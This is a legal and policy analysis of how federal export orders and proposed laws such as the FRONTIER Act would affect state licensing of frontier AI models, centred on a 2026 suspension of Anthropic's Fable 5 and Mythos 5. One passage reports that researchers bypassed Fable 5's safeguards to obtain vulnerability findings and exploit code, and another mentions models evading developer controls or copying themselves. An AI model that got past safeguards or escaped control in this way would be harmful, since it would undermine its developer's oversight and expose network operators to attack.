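Federal pressure is therefore likely to affect development licenses more than deployment licenses. New York and California have millions of customers to protect, and their leaders win votes by defying Trump. Many of the largest AI data centers are in Texas, Tennessee and Louisiana, where Republican-controlled legislatures want to attract more. Those states could stop a training run within their borders, but they are among the least likely to try.

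## The federal suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, while the Trump administration was pressing states not to regulate AI developers, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to either of two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without an export license. It dropped the requirement on June 30. Congress has never created a license for frontier models, so Commerce relied on a 2018 export statute.

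### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer networks.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive told officials about the findings.

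The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it turned Fable 5 into something like a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. That claim is specific enough for outsiders to check, but Anthropic has the most to gain from it.

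The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

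On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often.

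### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for something it could previously export freely. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

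Lutnick cited two grounds for the order, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly because the rule covers a short list of countries, while the order also cut off users in countries not on that list, such as Canada.

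Commerce is on firm ground with model weights. If Anthropic emailed the weights abroad, or gave a foreign employee in San Francisco access to them, it would be transferring the technology itself. (The regulations call the San Francisco case a "deemed export" to the employee's home country.)

Ordinary customers use the models remotely and never receive the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

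Commerce's best reply is that a foreign rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backward from the program to its source code.

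Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if people need them to develop attack software. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

No court has decided whether Commerce exceeded its authority under the 2018 act. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, claiming that it had, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, which left little for a judge to block. Such suits are hard to win anyway because Congress exempted export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

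### What federal silence did not protect

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licensing when he set up the voluntary testing framework ten days before the order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the order the "mandatory preclearance regime" that Trump had ruled out.

A developer cannot assume that federal officials will not intervene just because federal law is silent about frontier models. Congress had given the Commerce Department broad power over exports of new technology, and officials used that power to require a license for two products without publishing criteria for getting one.

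Enforcement discretion is different but can be just as unstable. In January 2025 the Biden administration put some model weights under export control. In May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and, according to Mondaq, adopted a policy of not enforcing it. A company that relied on such a policy could later be punished for past conduct, as could cannabis sellers who relied on the Cole memorandum.

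Anthropic broke no export rule by serving foreigners on June 10, because the license requirement did not exist until June 12. The requirement was lifted on June 30, not just left unenforced. Officials could quickly impose a new one, but it would apply only from then on.

Next time, officials may not need a letter to restrict a model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the White House asked it to. Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, but his company complied. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent?* (Hoefer, 2026) warns that decisions like these can add up to a rule that nobody proposed or debated.

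### A federal suspension of a state-licensed model

If New York had given Fable 5 a deployment license on June 9, the federal order would still have prevailed. New York could not have authorized service to a Canadian in Buffalo, just as Colorado cannot make a marijuana sale legal under federal law. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to obey the order, since a willful violation of the export act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

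The license would remain valid. The order did not mention Americans, so a developer that could identify its American users could keep serving them under its New York license.

The federal order would override some license conditions, however. If New York required uninterrupted service to hospitals, the order would still bar the developer from serving a hospital's foreign doctors. If New York forbade developers to treat customers differently by nationality, the developer could technically obey both governments by cutting off every customer, as Anthropic did. But in Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that a company can comply with conflicting state and federal laws by leaving the market. A court would probably suspend New York's condition for as long as the federal order lasted.

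This assumes the order was lawful. If a judge found that Commerce had no power over remote access, the order could not displace state law, and whether New Yorkers could use the model would again depend on the state license.

### A state refusal after the federal government has relented

If Commerce lifts its order and New York refuses the license, the refusal should stand under current law. Lutnick's decision removed a federal barrier, but it did not give Anthropic a federal right to sell. He wrote in his June 26 letter that "a license will no longer be required" for exports to the listed partners, whereas Thomas Gibbons held a federal license that authorized him to run his steamboats.

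Anthropic's lawyers would quote Lutnick's post on X, which said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A court is unlikely to give the word "approve" much weight, because a social media post is not federal law and the 2018 act lets Commerce control exports, not approve products for sale in New York. Anthropic can also obey both governments by not selling the model in New York, since federal law allows the sale but does not require it.

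A better argument is that New York would obstruct a federal purpose. Congress said in the 2018 act that officials should use export controls only as far as necessary, after considering the effect on the economy. Commerce had examined a security flaw and was satisfied with the fix, and New York would stop the model over the same flaw.

I don't think this is enough. Congress was limiting federal officials, and it did not say that a product safe to export must be legal to sell in every state. In a companion part of the same law, it expressly preempted state rules about foreign boycotts, so it knew how to displace state law.

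### Burma and the Holocaust insurers

The result could be different if New York's reason for refusing concerned foreigners. In 1996 Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying most goods and services from companies that did business in Burma, whose military government was notorious for its abuses. Three months later Congress imposed its own, milder sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them as conditions changed.

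The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law in Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000). Massachusetts and Congress both wanted Burma to reform, but the state was punishing companies that Congress had decided to leave alone. The president could not offer to lift all economic pressure in return for reform if Massachusetts would keep applying its own.

If New York refused to license Fable 5 because Commerce had let foreigners use it again, the state would be in much the same position as Massachusetts, keeping up a restriction that the president wanted to end. A rule denying licenses to developers with customers in Saudi Arabia would have the same problem. A refusal based on the danger to New Yorkers' hospitals and banks would not, since it would apply equally to a model that no foreigner could use.

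Garamendi, the case about Holocaust-era insurance, goes further because no federal statute conflicted with California's law. It also bears on licensing, because California's penalty for an insurer that failed to disclose its old European policies was to suspend its license to do business in the state.

President Clinton's agreement with Germany did not expressly preempt state law, but the majority found a clear conflict with his policy of settling the claims through voluntary cooperation. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the agreement did not address disclosure. She would have required the president to disavow such laws in a binding agreement before finding them preempted.

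Garamendi threatens a development license more than a deployment license. New York can keep a model from New Yorkers without affecting foreign relations, but a state that stops a training run also denies the model to every American ally. If the president had promised those allies access, a developer would have a serious argument under Garamendi. Without such a promise, the developer could cite only a general wish to stay ahead of China, which seems too vague to preempt a safety law.

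### Developers that work for the federal government

A developer with federal contracts has another defense. In the 1950s the construction company Leslie Miller won a contract to build on an Air Force base in Arkansas. It started work without a state contractor's license, and Arkansas prosecuted and fined it.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas (1956). Federal law already required the Air Force to choose a "responsible" bidder based on experience, finances and ability to do the work. Arkansas's licensing board considered similar factors, so requiring its license would have given the state "a virtual power of review" over the federal choice.

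The same reasoning would protect a developer that supplied the Pentagon. Anthropic makes models called Claude Gov for national security agencies. California could not require Anthropic to get a deployment license before delivering a Claude Gov model to a base in San Diego, because the Pentagon and its contractors test each model themselves before using it.

The immunity covers only the company's federal work. In 2018 a federal judge held that the District of Columbia could require a license to service private student loans, but not student loans owned by the federal government. Selling to the Pentagon would therefore not excuse a developer from getting a license to sell to New Yorkers.

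States may also regulate contractors in ways that don't second-guess the federal choice. In North Dakota v. United States (1990), the Supreme Court let the state require special labels on liquor sold to military bases, even though the labels raised its price. A state could probably make a federal contractor report safety incidents at its data center, as long as it required the same of other developers. In United States v. Washington (2022), the Court unanimously struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to people doing federal work at a nuclear site.

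A development license is harder to divide, because developers can sell versions of the same model to both the public and the government. If the Pentagon had paid for a training run, a state that blocked it would be overruling the Pentagon much as Arkansas tried to overrule the Air Force. But if a company trained a model for the market, hoping to sell the Pentagon a version later, there would be no federal choice to protect yet. If the hope of a sale were enough, any developer could escape state law by bidding for a small federal contract.

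### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

A company can also lose federal work quickly. By July 2025 Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

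Anthropic did not give in. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with it. Days later Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The statute he cited lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority, because the statute does not let him bar contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Anthropic therefore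 won no right to federal contracts, and without a contract it would have no contractor immunity from a state license requirement.

Some observers suspected that the June export order continued this dispute. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Lin ruled on the actions of February and March, and no court has found that the export order was retaliation. Her First Amendment reasoning would apply equally to a state official who revoked a developer's license because its chief executive had criticized the governor.

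Before the ban, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions. Such an order, if valid, would give a developer the strongest federal protection against a state licensing requirement. The act shields companies from damages and penalties for complying with these orders, so a state could not fine the developer for delivering an unlicensed model to the Pentagon.

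## Bills in Congress that would limit state licenses

Members of Congress have proposed several frontier AI laws of the kind the Commerce Department lacked when it acted against Anthropic. Nearly all would restrict the states as well as the developers, and none has become law. The table gives the likely effect of each proposal on a state license meant to prevent catastrophes.

| Proposal | Development license | Deployment license |
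|---|---|---|
| Budget clause, 2025 | Barred for ten years | Barred for ten years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Barred, if Congress wrote the framework into law | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Barred for three years | Stands if its conditions concern only how people use the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably barred | Probably barred for developers, but not for companies that only deploy models |
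| Senate draft, September 2026 | Probably barred | Probably barred |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Probably barred if it relies on outside assessments | Probably barred if it relies on outside assessments |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stands if it protects people better than federal law | Stands if it protects people better than federal law |

### From a ten-year ban to a three-year freeze

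Under the budget clause that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, neither license would have been enforceable.

The White House framework of March 20, 2026 recommends that states not regulate AI development. It is only a set of recommendations, so it has no preemption clause for a court to interpret, but a statute adopting that position would end the development license. The framework is less clear about deployment, though letting a state keep a model off its market would fit badly with the "minimally burdensome" standard the White House wants.

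On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would let states keep regulating how people use AI but bar them for three years from legislating on how companies build it. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Those duties would expire along with the ban unless Congress renewed them.

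The freeze would clearly block a development license, but a deployment license is harder to classify. *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that the draft would preserve state laws on "use or deployment", so New York could probably require a developer to screen its customers or monitor them for crime. If the state also asked how the developer had trained the model, a court might treat the license as a rule about development, just as the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a rule for slaughterhouses.

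The sponsors seem to have understood "development" broadly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the freeze to cover AB 2013, California's law on training data. If the freeze covered a law that only requires disclosure, it would surely also cover a license that depended on the same information.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the package. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill.

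### What the FRONTIER Act takes from the states

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill's preemption has no three-year limit and would last until Congress repealed it.

Under section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a covered subject. There are three covered subjects:

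- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their safety practices, test results and models' capabilities
- audits, certification and other assessments of how a developer handles catastrophic risks, by anyone except the developer
- reports to governments about safety incidents and other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm

The bill's savings clauses leave the states four kinds of law:

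- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for those who deploy or use AI systems, as long as the rules put no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release
- laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI

Section 9(b) addresses only the states, so opponents might challenge it under Murphy, the sports betting case. But the rest of the bill regulates developers directly, so the challenge would be weaker than one against a bill that only banned state AI laws.

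The timing would be worse for the states than under the workplace safety law in Gade, which displaces state rules only once a federal standard exists. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish their safety frameworks and get their first audits. For much of that year, states could not enforce their own versions of those duties, even though the federal versions would not yet apply.

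### Whether a license is a "new substantive obligation"

Developers would first cite the description of the second subject, which mentions requirements that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval as a condition of" developing or releasing a model. A license is an approval, and a duty not to train or sell a model without one is clearly a substantive obligation.

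A state could reply that this takes the words out of context, because they concern assessment by "a person other than its developer" and mention approval requirements only among the things such a person might assess. On the state's reading, it could not make outsiders check whether a developer had its license, but it could still require the license. The state could also argue that the bill covers private auditors and not a licensing agency, because courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include a government.

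These arguments about grammar are respectable, but they lead to the odd result that Congress would have let states forbid a model's release while stopping them from requiring a private audit of it. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and fifty separate approvals would be a worse patchwork than fifty audit rules. A state also could not rely on a presumption against preemption, because the Supreme Court said in Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust (2016) that it does not apply one when Congress has written an express preemption clause.

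A state could also base an argument on the word "new." It might mean new since the bill became law, which would spare the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois but not a later license. It might instead mean additional to federal duties, in which case a state could create a license that adds no standards and that its agency would grant to any developer that had met the federal requirements.

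Such a license might survive because it arguably adds a procedure but no substantive requirement. It would also be nearly useless, because the agency could never refuse a developer that had satisfied federal officials. If the agency could apply its own judgment about catastrophic risk, the license would impose a new substantive requirement.

A court would probably hold that the bill preempts the development license. It would probably also hold that the bill preempts the deployment license when a developer sells its own model. The second savings clause mentions deployment, but it protects rules for deployers, and the bill treats a company as a developer unless it is "solely a deployer". OpenAI and Anthropic both develop and deploy models, so the bill would treat them as developers.

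### Licenses the bill would leave alone

New York could still require a license from an accounting company that builds another firm's model into its software, or from a cloud company that rents out an open model. The state could not use that license to make the original developer change its training. If the cloud company retrained the model, different limits would apply because it would then be a developer itself.

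The bill also would not block a license with a different purpose. The second subject covers only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident in which a frontier model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A development license based on a data center's electricity use is outside that subject, as is most of Vanel's New York bill. New York could therefore require a license for a six-person company's credit-scoring program, but not for a frontier model on the grounds that it might help someone build a biological weapon.

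The definition covers only frontier models, so states could probably license smaller ones even for catastrophic risks. Federal officials may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, and each increase would return some models to state authority.

The savings clause on protecting minors may leave states the most room to require licenses. Unlike the savings clause on deployment, it has no exception for obligations on developers. A state could argue that it may require a deployment license for any chatbot that children are likely to use, which would include most of the popular ones. A court would probably allow license conditions on age checks and content about self-harm, but it would be suspicious of a condition about cyberattacks.

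A state could also refuse to buy unlicensed models for its own agencies. This would not keep those models from the public, but California is a big enough customer that developers might seek the license anyway.

### What the federal government could halt

Under the bill, a large frontier developer could not develop or deploy a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The requirement is a registration like New York's rather than a federal license for models, because the Commerce Department could not reject a statement on the grounds that it thought the model was dangerous.

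The biggest developers would also need a federally licensed verifier to assess them at least every six months. The verifier could not block a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending all or part of a model's training, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would take effect immediately, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask the department for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most unless the secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed.

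The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, generally, later models that the company trained largely on the original model's outputs. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

No court could block a provisional order, except in a case claiming that the power itself is unconstitutional. A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and would have to obey it in the meantime unless the judge suspended it.

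No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit looks like a response to orders such as the one against Fable 5. But a future secretary could probably still restrict a model under the export statute by citing a lesser danger, such as a foreign army getting access to it.

That limit applies only to federal officials, so the states might keep the power to order shutdowns. Emergency orders are not among the three subjects in section 9. The bill would displace the verification and incident reports in California's November plan, but it would let the state's attorney general receive the federal versions, and California could act on what it learned from them. A developer would argue that a state shutdown obstructs the careful federal procedure, particularly if the secretary had looked at the same evidence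 and declined to act. The state could answer, with good reason, that Congress made the procedure exclusive for federal officials and did not mention the states, even though it addressed them in the next section.

State attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for many violations. The Justice Department could take over by bringing its own case. This power would help states punish violations, but it would not replace the power to refuse a developer a license.

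### Anthropic's draft and the Senate's

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill by Anthropic that would make it harder for the federal government to halt an AI model. To stop a model, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the scale the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. The harm would have to come through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls.

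Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, having lost two models to an unexplained letter four months earlier. The arrangement is also easier to defend under the First Amendment, because the government would have to go to court and prove its case. But that would take time, since a judge would need to understand the evidence before anyone could stop a model that might already be copying itself.

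Anthropic's draft would override state rules on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. BusinessToday's account of the draft does not mention a clause about approvals, so a state might have a better argument that a bare licensing requirement survives. A license that depended on outside test results would still be at serious risk of being overridden.

Senators including John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a third approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators do not appear to have published a text, so people outside the talks cannot tell how far the override extends. A federal power to block models before release would be the closest thing yet to the federal license that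 Thomas Gibbons had, especially if the government cleared the models it did not block. Both state licenses would then be very hard to preserve without a savings clause.

The senators may not agree on a bill. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that they were divided over how far to go.

### Trahan's floor

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that proposes floor preemption, which would make the federal rules a minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Trahan promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, but had not done so by November 29.

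A federal floor is simple to apply when both governments set a number for the same requirement. If the federal government requires incident reports within 72 hours, a state rule of 48 hours is stricter. It is much less obvious whether a state license is stricter than a federal audit rule.

Suppose federal law gave a verifier full access to a developer every six months but no veto over its models, while New York required a license that depended mainly on the honesty of the company's managers. New York could keep a model off the market, but it would know far less about the model than the verifier would.

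New York's best argument is that a developer would have to obey both laws, so the federal audits would continue and the license could only add protection.

A license could make New Yorkers less safe in some cases, even if it made them safer overall. Suppose a developer discovered that criminals could get around its model's safeguards, and it retrained the model to stop them. If the license required New York to approve the new version, New Yorkers would have to keep using the vulnerable one while officials reviewed the fix. A sensible legislature would exempt urgent security fixes.

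Congress also has to choose who makes the comparison. If it doesn't specify, judges will decide in lawsuits, and different circuits will probably reach different answers. Congress could assign the job to the Commerce Department, but a secretary who disliked state regulation could then find every state license less protective.

The Clean Air Act has a better model. California may set its own car emission standards if it determines that they are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver unless it finds that this determination was arbitrary or finds one of a few other problems. A similar rule for AI would let a state defend its licensing system as a whole rather than each condition separately. It would not remove politics from the process, since administrations have fought over California's waivers for years.

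Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by adding a sentence that counts state licenses as more protective. Without that sentence, a state that had spent two years building a licensing agency might lose it because a judge found audits more protective.

A state license that survived federal preemption would still face the constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce. In New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire (1982), the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving existing state authority over electricity exports did not authorize New Hampshire to keep its hydroelectric power for its own residents. Congress must make its permission for states to burden interstate commerce unmistakably clear, and a federal minimum standard alone probably would not do that.

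### Who wants preemption, and who does not

State legislators have mostly opposed the three-year freeze. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against it, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Their worry seems justified, because development is difficult to separate from deployment.

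Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House opposed, signed the letter. According to Keith, Fiefia said at a panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states can test approaches for Congress to copy. But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act divides authority in a similar way. That division would rule out the safety plans and incident reports in his own bill, which he intends to bring back, but not its plan to protect children. It would also rule out a state license for frontier models.

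The technology industry wants one set of rules. Matt Schruers of CCIA, a technology trade group, told the panel that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses might leave states where compliance was too hard. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that rests on the group's own assumptions.

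That estimate is of little use for judging frontier licenses, because it covers state AI laws in general, and legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025. A license for a handful of frontier developers would not burden a small business directly, though it could delay the models the business relies on. The industry's argument about duplication is stronger, because several states could each spend months testing the same model for the same dangers.

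Safety groups are divided over the July bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill's outside assessments and enforcement powers but objected to its preemption and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The founder of the Canary Institute for AI Policy was more enthusiastic. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he praised the sponsors for closing gaps and shortening deadlines in the seven weeks after the first draft.

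EPIC, the privacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Its director, Alan Butler, told the December panel that such a federal law could become a common standard without a broad preemption clause, because ordinary conflict preemption would resolve direct conflicts with state law. A developer can obey federal rules and also get a state license, so state licensing would usually survive under his approach, and the industry would dislike it for that reason.

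### Before the new Congress meets

The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The election has since given Trahan a reason to wait, because Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build those systems' successors.

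Democrats can pass a federal floor through the House on their own, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto the bill, since a floor that preserves the strictest state laws is nearly the opposite of what he requested in his framework. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

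States may pass licensing laws before Congress acts, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. A state that passes one in 2027 would not know which version of the bill Congress will adopt. A court would probably strike the license down under the July text, but the state would have a chance to keep it under Trahan's revision.
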